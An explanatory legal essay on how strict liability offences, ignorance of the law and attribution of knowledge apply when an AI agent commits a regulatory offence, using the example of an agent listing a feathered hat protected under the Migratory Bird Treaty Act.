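# Strict Liability Offences and AI Agents That Cannot Know Every Law

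## Strict liability offences, and how an AI agent could commit one

A strict liability offence is a crime for which the prosecution need not prove a guilty mind, or even carelessness, on at least one element. Most are regulatory offences, covering food, medicines, pollution, wildlife, building work, road traffic and many trades, and a person can commit one while behaving decently. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as purchases, listings or filings, with little step-by-step instruction. An agent that buys, sells, ships and files for many people will eventually do something a regulation forbids, and often the person who set the task won't know about the regulation either.

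Lawyers and legislators disagree about what the law should do when an AI agent commits a strict liability offence. Some would hold the firms that build agents liable, however careful they were. Others would exempt those who took reasonable precautions, require agents to be built to refuse to break the law, or cut back strict liability offences. Judges developed this body of law long before software existed, in cases about druggists, builders and hunters.

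### The feather case

Suppose a woman clearing her late aunt's house gives an AI agent photographs of the contents and access to her account on an online marketplace, and tells it to sell everything. One item is a hat from about 1910 with white egret plumes. The agent writes a description, sets a price and posts the listing. Under United States law, the forbidden act is complete once the hat is listed, even if nobody has bid.

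The law in question is the Migratory Bird Treaty Act, which Congress passed in 1918 to carry out a treaty with Great Britain, acting for Canada, and later extended to treaties with Mexico, Japan and the Soviet Union. Its central section, in the U.S. Code, makes it unlawful to "offer for sale" any protected bird, any part of one, or any product made even partly from one, unless a regulation allows it. This includes clothing, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, which enforces the Act, mentions apparel by name in its manual *Migratory Bird Permits*. The Act protects 1,106 species, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Migratory Bird Treaty Act (MBTA)* (2025), and the official list in the Federal Register (2023) includes the great egret and the snowy egret.

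The age of the hat makes no difference. Traders in Native American artefacts challenged this rule in the 1970s, after federal prosecutors charged two of them over objects whose feathers were older than the legal protection. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *Andrus v. Allard* (1979). It read the Act, and a companion statute on eagles, as allowing the government to ban the sale of feathers whenever the bird died. Discussing the eagle statute, the justices reasoned that nobody can reliably date a feather, so a seller can easily pass off a new one as old. They also held that the ban was not a taking of the traders' property, because the traders could still keep the objects.

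The current regulation draws the same line. Under *Scope of regulations* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, people may possess and transport birds and feathers lawfully acquired before protection began, but may not sell them or offer them for sale. So the niece may keep the hat or send it to a cousin in a properly marked parcel, but she may not list it for sale. Reasoning from the law's purpose would not help her much either. According to the Fish and Wildlife Service's page *Feathers and the Law*, there is no exemption for moulted feathers or feathers from birds killed by cars. People may sell feathers from lawfully hunted ducks and geese for pillows and fishing flies, but *Commercial use of feathers*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids selling the same feathers for hats. Even an agent with excellent common sense would get this distinction wrong without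 access to the text.

Breaking the ban is a misdemeanour, punishable under the U.S. Code by up to six months in prison, a fine of up to $15,000, or both. Anyone who "knowingly" sells a protected bird or offers one for sale commits a separate felony, punishable by up to two years in prison. The section caps the felony fine at $2,000, less than the misdemeanour maximum, because Congress raised only the misdemeanour fine in 1998. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that a general sentencing statute raises the maximum felony fine to $250,000.

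Until 1986 the felony was also a strict liability offence. In *United States v. Wulff* (1985) the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this violated the constitutional guarantee of due process, because someone with an entirely innocent state of mind could suffer a severe penalty and serious damage to their reputation. Congress responded by adding the word "knowingly". The Senate report on the amendment made clear that the misdemeanour would remain a strict liability offence.

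How much the word protects the niece depends on what she has to know. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practitioners' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, gives the usual American reading: a person acts knowingly when aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal, even if unaware that it is unlawful. So the niece usually has no defence if she didn't know the rule, but she might have one if she didn't know the plumes came from an egret. Suppose, though, that the agent recognised the plumes from the photograph and wrote "genuine egret" in the listing. Whether the agent's recognition counts as the niece's knowledge is a question of attribution, which means legally treating one actor's conduct or knowledge as another's. The rules on attribution developed around employees and companies.

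A federal prosecutor is unlikely to pursue a case over one hat. The prosecutions on record involve more deliberate trade. For example, a Californian received 24 months in prison after admitting that he had offered and sold golden eagle and hawk feathers, according to the Department of Justice's *Seller of Golden Eagle and Hawk Feathers Sentenced to 2 Years*. The data service TRAC, in *Taking, killing, or possessing migratory birds unlawful*, showed eight convictions under the central section for part of fiscal year 2026. But online listings do attract attention. One led to federal charges against a New Mexico resident for selling and offering eagle feathers, according to the Fish and Wildlife Service's *Internet Posting Leads To Successful Recovery of Protected Eagle Feathers* (2014). An agent that makes this mistake for one user will probably make it for every user selling similar items.

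### The parts of a crime

Criminal lawyers divide an offence into the prohibited act, or actus reus, and the guilty mind, or mens rea. Mens rea usually means intention, knowledge or recklessness. A reckless person sees a risk and takes it anyway. Negligence is a lower grade of fault, in which the person did not see the risk but a reasonable person would have. A single statute may use several grades. In the bird Act, the felony of selling requires knowledge, while the misdemeanour of offering feathers for sale requires no fault. Hunting over bait has required at least negligence since 1998, when Congress limited the offence to a hunter who "knows or reasonably should know" that someone has baited the area.

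Strict liability usually applies to only some elements of an offence. Even under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act, the defendant must have acted voluntarily. The Fifth Circuit relied on this in *United States v. CITGO Petroleum Corp.* (2015) when it reversed an oil company's conviction for the deaths of birds that had flown into its tanks. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court reasoned that a hunter who shoots a protected bird he mistakes for another species is guilty, because he aimed at the bird on purpose, but a driver who hits a bird by accident is not, because she did nothing deliberate towards it.

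An agent's listing looks like the hunter's shot, because the agent posted that hat for sale with that description and lacked only an appreciation of the feathers' legal status. The niece's position is less clear. Her instruction was deliberate, but it concerned the contents of a house, and she may never have seen the hat. *CITGO* was decided on the meaning of "take", so it does not settle what it means to "offer for sale" through a machine.

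She could draw a different argument from a Tenth Circuit case, *United States v. Apollo Energies, Inc.* (2010). Oil operators argued that the Act reached so much conduct that nobody could have fair notice of it. The judges answered that the actions it criminalised "may be legion, but they are not vague". Still, they held that due process allowed conviction for accidental bird deaths only where the defendant could reasonably have foreseen them. They upheld two convictions because the Fish and Wildlife Service had warned the industry about its equipment well before the birds died, and set aside one for a death that came before any such warning. By analogy, a user might argue that she could not have foreseen that "sell the lot" would lead to trade in egret feathers. A developer could argue the same, but that argument would weaken with every publicised incident.

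The clearest scheme for sorting offences by fault comes from the Supreme Court of Canada, in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978). A city had hired a contractor to dispose of its rubbish, and the contractor dumped it beside a creek. Ontario charged the city with causing or permitting pollution. Canadian judges had until then treated an offence either as requiring mens rea or as admitting no excuse at all, and neither seemed right for a city that might or might not have supervised its contractor properly. Justice Dickson, for a unanimous court, set out three kinds of offence:

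- *Mens rea offences*, where the prosecution must prove intention, knowledge or recklessness.
- *Strict liability offences*, where the prosecution proves only the prohibited act, and the defendant escapes by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it took all reasonable care or reasonably believed in a state of facts that would have made the act innocent.
- *Absolute liability offences*, where proof of the act is enough and care is no defence.

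In Canadian law, a defendant can avoid conviction for a strict liability offence by showing due diligence. The court held that the pollution offence was one of strict liability and sent the case back for a new trial, where the city could try to show that it had been careful.

The terms are used more loosely outside Canada. American and English lawyers commonly call an offence "strict liability" if any element needs no proof of fault, whether or not the defendant can plead due care. They could therefore correctly call both the American feather offence and a Canadian pollution offence strict, though a careful defendant would fare very differently under them. The feather misdemeanour has no due diligence defence in its text and comes close to what Canadians call absolute liability. It would probably not survive in that form in Canada, because the Supreme Court there held in the *B.C. Motor Vehicle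 Act* reference (1985) that absolute liability combined with possible imprisonment breaches the Charter of Rights.

### When a statute is silent about fault

Legislatures often forbid an act without saying whether the offence requires a particular mental state. Judges then have to decide whether it is a strict liability offence, and an AI agent's user may not learn the answer until someone prosecutes.

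American law at first favoured the prosecution. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), the defendants had sold derivatives of opium and coca without the official order form. They objected that the indictment did not allege that they knew what the drugs were, but the Supreme Court held that it did not have to. Congress had weighed the injustice of punishing an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers, and had chosen to make sellers find out at their peril what they were selling. *Dotterweich* and *Park* later extended this reasoning to company officers.

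*Morissette v. United States* (1952) limited strict liability. A scrap collector found spent bomb casings on an Air Force practice range and thought they had been abandoned, so he took them, flattened them and sold them for $84. The government charged him with converting its property and argued that his honest belief was irrelevant because Congress had not mentioned intent. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because theft had always required a guilty intent, and a statute's silence did not remove that requirement. Justice Jackson contrasted theft with "public welfare offences", which are modern regulatory crimes. These typically carry small penalties and little disgrace, and a defendant can usually avoid them with no more care than society may reasonably expect.

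In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man with an unregistered rifle said he did not know it could fire automatically. The Court required the government to prove that he did know, partly because many Americans own guns lawfully, so owning one does not alert a person to strict regulation, and partly because the offence carried up to ten years in prison. Feathered hats seem closer to rifles than to opium in this respect, because few people who handle one suspect that it is regulated. That argument would probably fail against the bird Act's misdemeanour, given the long line of decisions on the Act, but it would have force against a new offence whose wording also did not mention a mental state.

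Where an Act is silent on mens rea, English courts start from the presumption that the offence requires it. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), a teacher had let rooms in a farmhouse to tenants who smoked cannabis there without her knowledge. Magistrates convicted her of being concerned in managing premises used for that purpose, but the House of Lords quashed the conviction. Lord Reid explained that judges must presume that Parliament did not mean to make criminals of people who were in no way blameworthy.

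*Gammon v Attorney-General of Hong Kong* (1984) sets the test for displacing that presumption. Part of a building site had collapsed after the builders departed from the approved plans, and the Privy Council had to decide whether they were guilty only if they knew the departure was material. Lord Scarman held that the presumption of mens rea is especially strong where an offence is "truly criminal", and that only clear words or a necessary implication can displace it. The statute must also deal with a matter of social concern, such as public safety. Even then, the presumption stands unless strict liability would serve the statute's purpose by encouraging greater vigilance. The builders lost, even though the maximum penalty included three years in prison.

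Penalties alone, then, are a poor guide. In *Staples*, the court treated a long sentence as a sign that Congress wanted proof of knowledge, yet the courts in *Balint* and *Gammon* upheld strict liability for offences punishable with years in prison. *Gammon*'s requirement that strict liability encourage vigilance is more interesting for AI agents, because it makes whether an offence is strict depend partly on a prediction about how people will behave. It was reasonable to suppose that site managers would inspect more carefully if mistakes were crimes. A conviction over the hat might lead the niece to read every listing before it goes live, which would defeat much of the purpose of the agent, or to stop using one. The developer could do far more to prevent the offence, but the threat of conviction would encourage it to do so only if it could be held liable.

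### Why legislatures use them, and why people object

Part of the case for strict liability is administrative. Regulators deal with many small violations, and proving what each defendant knew would cost more than most of the violations are worth. The *Allard* decision shows a related concern with evasion, since poachers could pass off new feathers as old if old feathers were legal to sell. Another argument is that people who choose to deal in dangerous or regulated goods are better placed than the public to prevent harm, and holding them liable regardless of excuses gives them a reason to look for problems before harm occurs.

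The Second Circuit drew on several of these reasons in *United States v. FMC Corp.* (1978), when it upheld the conviction of a pesticide maker whose waste pond had poisoned migrating birds. It reasoned, among other things, that the Act specified no mental state, the fines were small, Congress had recognised the importance of protecting the birds, and the company had failed to keep lethal chemicals out of the pond.

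The main objection to these offences is that the state should not punish people who did nothing wrong. In *Wulff*, the court accepted a version of this objection where the penalty was severe. Justice Dickson also doubted their usefulness, because someone already taking every reasonable precaution has little reason to take more if no amount of care counts as a defence. A third objection is their broad reach, which has led reformers in the United States to try to cut their number. The *FMC* judges saw that their reading of the Act could make criminals of people whose windows birds fly into, but they trusted prosecutors not to bring such cases and courts to impose only nominal fines if prosecutors did. Other federal judges quoted by the Congressional Research Service were not satisfied, and one wrote that "prosecutorial discretion is not a limiting principle of statutory interpretation".

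AI agents complicate both sides of this argument. The claim that traders should learn the rules of their trade assumes that they chose the trade. A druggist knows that he sells drugs, but someone who asks an agent to sell the contents of a house may become a dealer in wildlife, antique firearms and prescription medicines within an hour, without intending to. This strengthens the complaint that strict liability is unfair. On the other hand, much of the unfairness in *Balint*-style rules came from the difficulty of finding out the law, and an agent can search a code of regulations in seconds. If it can do so reliably, which is an empirical question, a listing made without checking looks less like bad luck. Prosecutors' discretion may also work tolerably for a few hats a year, but it was not meant for a marketplace where the same software lists thousands.

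### What a careful defendant can plead

Legal systems differ considerably in how they treat a defendant who took care. The American feather misdemeanour is near the harsh end because taking care is not a defence under the Act, though it may persuade a prosecutor to be lenient or reduce the sentence.

Under American sanctions law, a firm's care formally counts only in setting the penalty. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control can impose civil penalties on a firm that deals with a sanctioned person without knowing it. A criminal conviction under the same legislation requires wilfulness, so these civil penalties are not strict liability offences in the proper sense, but they will have a similar effect on a firm whose purchasing agent has paid the wrong supplier. Under the Office's enforcement guidelines, a sound compliance programme counts in the firm's favour and voluntary disclosure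 generally halves the starting figure for the penalty, but neither means that no violation took place. A deployer, meaning the business that puts an agent to work, therefore has some reason to build in screening and disclose violations, but no assurance that it will avoid a penalty.

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a person is not responsible for a strict liability offence if they considered whether certain facts existed, reasonably but wrongly believed that they did, and would have committed no offence had they been right. This defence of reasonable mistake of fact is not available for absolute liability offences. A seller who examined the plumes and reasonably took them for dyed chicken feathers could use it. A seller who never considered what the plumes were could not, and most people who delegate a job to an agent are in that position. The Code's drafters had no occasion to decide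 whether a user could rely on the agent's having considered the question in her place. Allowing that would be odd, but so would giving no weight to a careful check by software. In any case, the defence does not cover a mistake about whether selling egret feathers is lawful.

Under section 21 of the British Food Safety Act 1990, defendants have a defence if they prove that they "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to avoid the offence being committed by themselves or by a person under their control. A shop that neither prepared nor imported the food has an easier defence if someone outside its control was at fault and the shop either made reasonable checks or, for goods not sold under its own name, could not reasonably have been expected to know of the offence. For an AI agent, a defence of this kind would focus on what the deployer let the agent do unsupervised,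 what it tested, and whether anyone read the logs. The shop could hardly name its own agent as the other person at fault, since software is not a person, but it might try to name the developer.

Under European data-protection law, a regulator must establish fault before it can fine anyone. The Berlin regulator had fined the housing company Deutsche Wohnen about €14.5 million, chiefly for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in that case that a regulator may fine a company without first attributing the breach to a named individual, but only if the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and that national law may not remove this condition. The company need not have known that it was breaking the rules; it is enough that it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement.

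The British and European rules both depend on reasonable care, but they have different effects when nobody can reconstruct why an agent acted as it did. The missing evidence hurts the defendant under the Food Safety Act, which requires the defendant to prove diligence, but it hurts the regulator under the data-protection rule, at least where the outcome itself does not suggest negligence. Who bears the burden of proof may matter more than how the statute words the standard when a system's own makers often cannot explain its choices.

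### Strict liability in the civil courts

Public debate about AI often uses "strict liability" in a different sense, to mean a duty to pay compensation for harm however careful one was. This is its meaning in tort law, which covers the civil wrongs for which people sue one another. "No-fault civil liability" is a less confusing name for it. For example, a keeper of wild animals must typically pay for injuries the animals cause, even if the fences were good.

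No-fault civil liability arises when a victim suffers a loss, and the victim sues and receives the money. A strict liability offence requires only the forbidden act, and the state prosecutes and keeps any fine. Conviction may also bring prison, a criminal record or the loss of a licence. A business can normally insure against having to pay compensation and treat the premium as a cost of its activity, but insurance against criminal penalties is often unavailable or unenforceable. Courts sometimes use reasoning from one kind of liability in cases about the other. In *FMC*, the Second Circuit supported a criminal conviction by comparing the manufacture of toxic pesticides to the dangerous activities for which tort law imposes liability without fault.

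Scholars who write about crime and AI tend to prefer civil liability to criminal punishment. Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024), in *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law*, observe that the makers of a robot that causes an accident are criminally liable only for negligence or recklessness, unless a legislature has created a strict liability regulatory offence. For self-learning machines, they favour licensing and compensation without proof of individual negligence, and would abandon punishing people merely for developing and selling such machines. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, likewise conclude that expanding civil liability, with modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, would be better than punishing the AI itself. They are troubled by cases where a machine in effect commits a crime but no identifiable person has acted with criminal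 fault. Just Security describes the same gap, in which a model's unpredictability arguably protects its developer when the prosecution must prove knowledge or wilfulness.

The gap is much narrower for strict liability offences, which require no guilty mind, but a court still has to decide whose act it was. Compensation does little here, because there may be no one to compensate. Abbott and Sarch begin with Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program with a weekly budget of $100 in bitcoin bought goods from an online marketplace and had them sent to a Swiss gallery. Its purchases included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police seized the program and everything it had bought, and later returned all of it except the Ecstasy. No one had suffered a loss to sue over. The same is true of the hat, whose feathers came from egrets that died more than a century ago. If a legislature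 made developers pay for every injury their agents cause, and did nothing else, the niece would still face the same charge.

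## Ignorance of the law as an excuse

If a prosecutor charged the niece over the hat, she would probably say first that she had never heard of a ban on selling egret feathers. Ignorance of the law is no defence in most legal systems. The U.S. Supreme Court called this rule "deep in our law" in *Lambert v. California* (1957), but made one of the few exceptions to it in the same opinion.

She might have a better defence if she had been mistaken about the facts rather than the law. A seller who thinks the plumes are synthetic makes a mistake of fact, while one who knows they came from an egret but not that the sale is illegal makes a mistake of law. A mistake of fact defeats any charge that requires knowledge of that fact, so it would be a defence to the bird Act's felony. A reasonable mistake of fact would also generally excuse a strict liability offence in Canada or Australia, but not the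 American misdemeanour. A mistake of law is ordinarily no defence to any of these charges.

### Three reasons for the rule

The nineteenth-century English jurist John Austin defended the rule by arguing that almost every defendant would plead ignorance if the plea worked, and that courts could rarely discover what a defendant had known or could have found out. Such proof is difficult but possible, since American prosecutors do prove knowledge of the law in tax cases, often from circumstantial evidence. An AI agent also leaves better evidence than a person's memory, because its log may record whether it searched for rules about feathers, which page it opened and what it did next. However, the log is evidence only of what the agent looked up. Unless the agent showed the niece what it had found, her own state of mind is as hard to prove as it would have been in Austin's day.

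Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the better reason for refusing the excuse was that it would reward ignorance, when lawmakers want people to learn and obey the rules. This argument is stronger when an agent can search a legal code in seconds. A milliner in 1918 might have needed a lawyer to learn about the new Act, whereas the niece only needed to ask her agent. If ignorance excused her, she would have a reason to turn off the agent's legal checks. But the threat of punishment can prompt people to search only if they suspect that a law might apply, and few people suspect that a hat could be illegal. Under the rule, a user whose agent searched carefully and missed the regulation is also as guilty as one whose agent never looked, so an excuse limited to reasonable mistakes might encourage searching more effectively.

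The American scholar Jerome Hall argued in the mid-twentieth century that law has to be objective, because if a defendant's belief about the law could excuse him, the law in his case would be whatever he believed it to be. Fast legal searching does not weaken this argument, which now also applies to AI agents. Two products may answer the same legal question differently, and if users could rely on the answers, whether a sale was punishable would depend on which software the seller had bought. A critic can reply that an excuse does not change the law, because a court can declare a sale unlawful and still find the seller blameless. German courts have taken this approach for decades.

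### How much law there is

The demand that people know the law was easier to defend when there was less of it. In the early 1980s, officials at the U.S. Department of Justice went through the U.S. Code's roughly 23,000 pages by hand and counted about 3,000 federal crimes. In 1998, the American Bar Association did a keyword search for variants of "fine" and "imprison" and counted 1,020 sections and subsections that created crimes, but did not estimate how many crimes each contained. In the Heritage Foundation's *Revisiting the Explosive Growth of Federal Crimes* (2008), law professor John Baker added later statutes to these totals and estimated that there were at least 4,450 federal crimes at the end of 2007.

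Canaparo, McLaughlin and colleagues (2022) made the most careful count so far in *Count the Code*. They wrote a program to search the Code for twelve phrases such as "shall be guilty of", and it found 1,510 criminal sections. To check the program, they read 100 sections that contained a phrase and 100 that didn't. Of the first group, 98 created a crime, and none of the second group did. They then counted the crimes in random samples by hand, finding an average of about three per section in the main criminal title and four elsewhere, and from these averages estimated that the Code contained 5,199 crimes as of 2019. The number of sections is more reliable than the number of crimes, which depends on how one divides a section. For example, the central section of the bird Act forbids hunting, killing, possessing, buying and selling, among other things, and a reader could call that one crime or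 a dozen.

None of these counts includes crimes created by regulations. The usual figure for those is 300,000, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Severino (2026), in *From Tool to Weapon*, traces it to a 1991 law review article, which took it from a 1990 footnote. Severino, a Heritage Foundation vice president giving his own views to a House subcommittee, adds that nobody knows the true number with confidence.

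President Trump made the same complaint in a May 2025 executive order, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, which puts the Code of Federal Regulations at over 48,000 sections and 175,000 pages. The section count may be a mistake, since Canaparo and colleagues give 48,367 as the number of sections in the U.S. Code, which contains statutes rather than regulations.

The order told every agency to list its criminal regulatory offences, with the penalty and mental state for each. The Department of Justice (2026) listed 62 of its own. It explained that it mostly enforces statutes and had told its staff to prioritise offences it had enforced, threatened to enforce or meant to enforce. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's list includes dozens of offences, according to Orrick's *CFPB and OCC release lists of criminal regulatory offenses* (2026), and the Environmental Protection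 Agency published a list on the same day in May 2026. The Department of the Interior, which is responsible for the feather regulations, promised to deliver its list that month. These lists should eventually give a better figure than a footnote from 1990, but a list that prioritises offences officials mean to enforce will be incomplete.

Counting federal crimes is hard partly because Congress has scattered them throughout the Code and has no standard wording for creating one. Regulations add a further problem because the rule and the penalty are usually in different places. One of Severino's examples is the federal crime of selling a toy marble across state lines without a label saying it is a marble. The labelling rule is in a product-safety regulation and the punishment is in a statute in another code, so someone who read only the regulation might not realise that breaking it was a crime.

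Some offences also depend on whether another law was broken. The Lacey Act generally prohibits dealing in wildlife that someone has already taken, possessed, transported or sold illegally (Congressional Research Service, *Criminal Lacey Act Offenses*, 2025). A seller may therefore need to know how an object was acquired as well as what it is. State and local offences add to the federal ones. An agent can read 175,000 pages faster than any lawyer, but it still has to work out which two or three provisions apply to a hat in a photograph.

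### Passive conduct and lack of notice

The best-known American exception comes from *Lambert*. A Los Angeles ordinance required anyone with a felony conviction to register with the police if they stayed in the city for more than five days. Virginia Lambert had lived there for over seven years and had a forgery conviction. The trial judge refused her evidence that she did not know of the duty, so the courts had to assume on appeal that she did not. She received a $250 fine and three years' probation. The Supreme Court reversed her conviction five to four, holding that due process required proof that she knew or probably knew of the duty.

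The majority stressed that her conduct was "wholly passive". She had merely been in the city, which would not prompt anyone to ask about registration. It distinguished this from positive acts, and from laws that require businesses to register. Justice Frankfurter, dissenting, thought the distinction between acting and failing to act could not support a constitutional rule, and predicted that the decision would become "a derelict on the waters of the law". He was largely right. The Eighth Circuit later described *Lambert* as "a very limited exception" and held that it could not help a defendant whose ignorance was objectively unreasonable.

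*Lambert* would not help the niece, because offering a hat for sale is an act. It might help a user whose agent failed to file a form that she had no reason to know about. But most of the forms an agent is likely to miss concern business activity, and the majority did not extend its holding to those.

### Offences that require knowledge of the law

Congress can make knowledge of the law part of an offence, usually by using the word "willfully", and ignorance of the law is then a defence. John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing tax returns after a group of tax protesters persuaded him that he owed nothing. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a sincere belief that the tax code did not cover his wages would defeat the charge, even if the belief was unreasonable. His belief that the tax laws were unconstitutional was no defence, because someone who thinks a law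 is invalid still knows what it requires.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler had split up a large cash payment so that banks would not report it. The Court required proof that he knew that splitting it was illegal, since people may have innocent reasons for breaking up cash transactions. Congress removed the requirement within the year. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a man who had sold guns without a licence argued that he did not know about the licensing rule. The Court held that he only had to know he was breaking the law in some way, and limited the stricter approach of *Cheek* and *Ratzlaf* to "highly technical statutes" that could catch people doing apparently innocent things.

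That description fits the feather ban well, but the bird Act's felony provision uses the word "knowingly", which usually requires knowledge only of the facts. In *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971), a company had shipped sulphuric acid without the required description on the shipping papers. The Supreme Court held that a statute punishing anyone who "knowingly violates" a regulation required knowledge of the facts alone. The majority reasoned that anyone handling dangerous products must be presumed to know that regulations exist.

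The niece's best argument on the felony comes from *Rehaif v. United States* (2019). Hamid Rehaif came to the United States on a student visa, lost his university place and later fired two guns at a shooting range. He was sentenced to 18 months in prison for possessing guns while in the country illegally, although the jury did not have to decide whether he knew his immigration status. The Supreme Court reversed the decision. It distinguished ignorance of the law that forbids the conduct, which is no excuse, from a mistake about a "collateral" legal matter that is an element of the offence. Rehaif's immigration status was a legal question of the second kind, so if he was mistaken about it, he lacked the knowledge the offence required. The Court had reasoned similarly in *Liparota v. United States* (1985), where the prosecution had to prove that a man charged with acquiring food stamps in an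 unauthorised way knew that it was unauthorised.

The niece could therefore argue that she knew the plumes came from an egret but not that egrets are protected, and that protected status is a legal matter of the same kind. This argument would probably fail. In *United States v. Pitrone* (1997), the First Circuit upheld a taxidermist's felony conviction under the bird Act without requiring proof that he knew the sale was illegal. *Pitrone* came before *Rehaif*, so a defendant could try to reopen the point, but even one who succeeded could still be convicted of the misdemeanour, which requires no knowledge.

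### Official advice, and the German and South African rules

The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, provides two defences in section 2.04(3). The first applies when the defendant did not know of the law and nobody had published it or made it reasonably available. The second applies when the defendant reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that turned out to be wrong, such as a statute, a judgment, a permit, or an interpretation by the body that enforces the law. The defendant must prove whichever defence they raise. The Code applies only where a state has adopted it, but federal courts reach a similar result on official advice through the due process clause.

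This exception could save the niece even from the misdemeanour, because it rests on the unfairness of the government punishing what its own officials approved. If she had asked the Fish and Wildlife Service about the hat and been told clearly but mistakenly that she could sell it, she would have a good defence. The same assurance from her AI agent would not be enough, since neither the agent nor its developer is a public authority. A wrong answer from the Service's own chatbot would be a harder case. For an offence like Cheek's, by contrast, a wrong answer from any AI system could help the user's defence, as evidence that the user sincerely misunderstood the law.

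German law is more generous in principle. Under section 17 of the Criminal Code, a person who does not realise that an act is unlawful acts without guilt if the mistake was unavoidable. If it was avoidable, the court may reduce the sentence. The act remains unlawful either way, which answers Hall's worry about objectivity. But German courts set a high standard for unavoidability. They expect people to consider whether their conduct is lawful and to ask a competent adviser when they have reason for doubt. The niece could say that nothing about an old hat gave her reason for doubt. A prosecutor would reply that she had a tool that could have checked in seconds. If courts accept that reply, the excuse will cover fewer mistakes by anyone who uses an agent, because the agent could easily have checked the law.

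South Africa's highest court went furthest, in *S v De Blom* (1977). A woman leaving the country took jewellery and foreign currency with her without the permission required by exchange-control regulations. The court rejected the idea that everyone is presumed to know the law. It held that genuine ignorance of the law is an excuse, even if unreasonable, where an offence requires intention, but that the ignorance must be reasonable where negligence is enough. The court disbelieved her claim of ignorance about the currency but acquitted her over the jewellery. Under *De Blom*, the niece would have a strong defence if the feather offence required intention and an arguable one if it required negligence. She would have no defence if the offence required no fault, because there would be no fault element for her ignorance to disprove.

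### Whose ignorance counts

The niece may know nothing about feathers while her agent identifies the species from a photograph. Civil courts often treat people as knowing what their human representatives know, which lawyers call imputed knowledge. If a firm's purchasing manager learns that goods are stolen, the firm usually can't claim that it bought them in good faith. Criminal courts are much more reluctant to impute knowledge to an individual, who does not become a knowing offender because an assistant noticed something and kept quiet. The doctrine fits software even less well. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a widely cited summary of the case law, treats computer programs as instruments of their users rather than as representatives. So if the agent wrote "genuine egret" in the listing and the niece never read it, the government would struggle to prove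 the felony against her.

Companies are more exposed because they can know things only through people. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer made 31 large cash withdrawals, each time using several cheques for less than $10,000 apiece. Federal law required the bank to report cash transactions above that amount, but it filed no reports. The evidence suggested that some employees knew about the withdrawals and others knew about the reporting duty. The trial judge told jurors to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what all its employees knew, and the First Circuit upheld the conviction. Without this rule, a company could escape liability by dividing its work so that no single employee knew enough. The court also accepted that "flagrant organizational indifference" to the duty could show wilfulness, according to the case summary on LexPlug.

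Other courts have resisted this reasoning, at least for intent. A practitioners' article on Mondaq, a legal-news site, relies on *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc.* (2009), in which the D.C. Circuit looked for wrongful intent in specific employees. The two positions are partly compatible, since a company can combine facts from different departments more plausibly than it can have a dishonest purpose that nobody in it held.

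Suppose a house-clearance firm uses the same agent. Nobody at the firm has heard of the bird Act, but the model's training data included its text. It would be a bad idea for a court to treat the firm as knowing the rule. Large models train on a great deal of published law, so any business using one would be treated as knowing most of that law, and proving wilfulness would become a formality. A law's presence in the training data is also poor evidence that the model will apply it. A model may recite the Act when asked about it and still fail to apply it when pricing a hat.

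The data may also be out of date. The Mondaq article describes a hypothetical trading firm whose agent learned from a version of the U.S. Code older than 2010, when Congress explicitly banned "spoofing", which means placing orders to move the market while intending to cancel them. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does a lot of it. The article suggests that a prosecutor probably could not convict anyone. The main obstacle is that no person at the firm knew what the agent was doing. The outdated text matters less, because a human trader who spoofed under the same mistaken belief would usually have no defence.

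A warning in a log is more like an ordinary company record. Suppose the clearance firm's agent writes "plumes look like egret, sale may be illegal" in a log that nobody reads, and then posts the listing. If a clerk had written the same note, the firm would be treated as knowing its contents under the reasoning in *Bank of New England*, and a prosecutor would say that the firm should not be better off for having replaced the clerk. The defence would answer that the doctrine combines only the knowledge of employees, which software is not, and that a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable account of why it acted. The law on this is unsettled, and the collective-knowledge doctrine is disputed. The prosecutor might do better to argue organisational indifference. One unread entry would be weak evidence of indifference, but a firm that let thousands of such warnings accumulate and never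 assigned anyone to look at them would be hard to defend.

### Choosing not to know

Deliberately avoiding knowledge does not always protect a defendant from liability. The US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a civil patent case in which it drew on criminal law. A Hong Kong company had copied a French firm's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough.

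The niece was not wilfully blind if it never occurred to her that the hat might be a problem. A dealer in old clothes could be accused of wilful blindness if he had already received several warnings about plumes, suspected that the next hat also had egret feathers, and told his agent to stop identifying feathers. So could a developer whose managers believed that the agent was probably listing protected species and removed the feature that flagged them. Some federal appeal courts have also accepted wilful blindness in place of knowledge of a legal duty, so an instruction such as "don't tell me about legal problems" could be damaging even where the offence requires wilfulness.

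### When the agent gives a warning

If the agent tells the niece that the plumes are egret and she sells the hat anyway, she can no longer say she did not know what she was selling. She may then be guilty of the felony rather than the misdemeanour, and the felony carries a longer prison term. Knowledge of the facts is normally enough for the felony, even if the agent never mentioned the law. If the agent also told her that the sale was illegal, the warning could prove wilfulness under other statutes and would make prosecution more likely. The Department of Justice lists, among the factors it will consider before charging a regulatory offence, whether the suspect knew of the regulation and knew that the conduct was unlawful.

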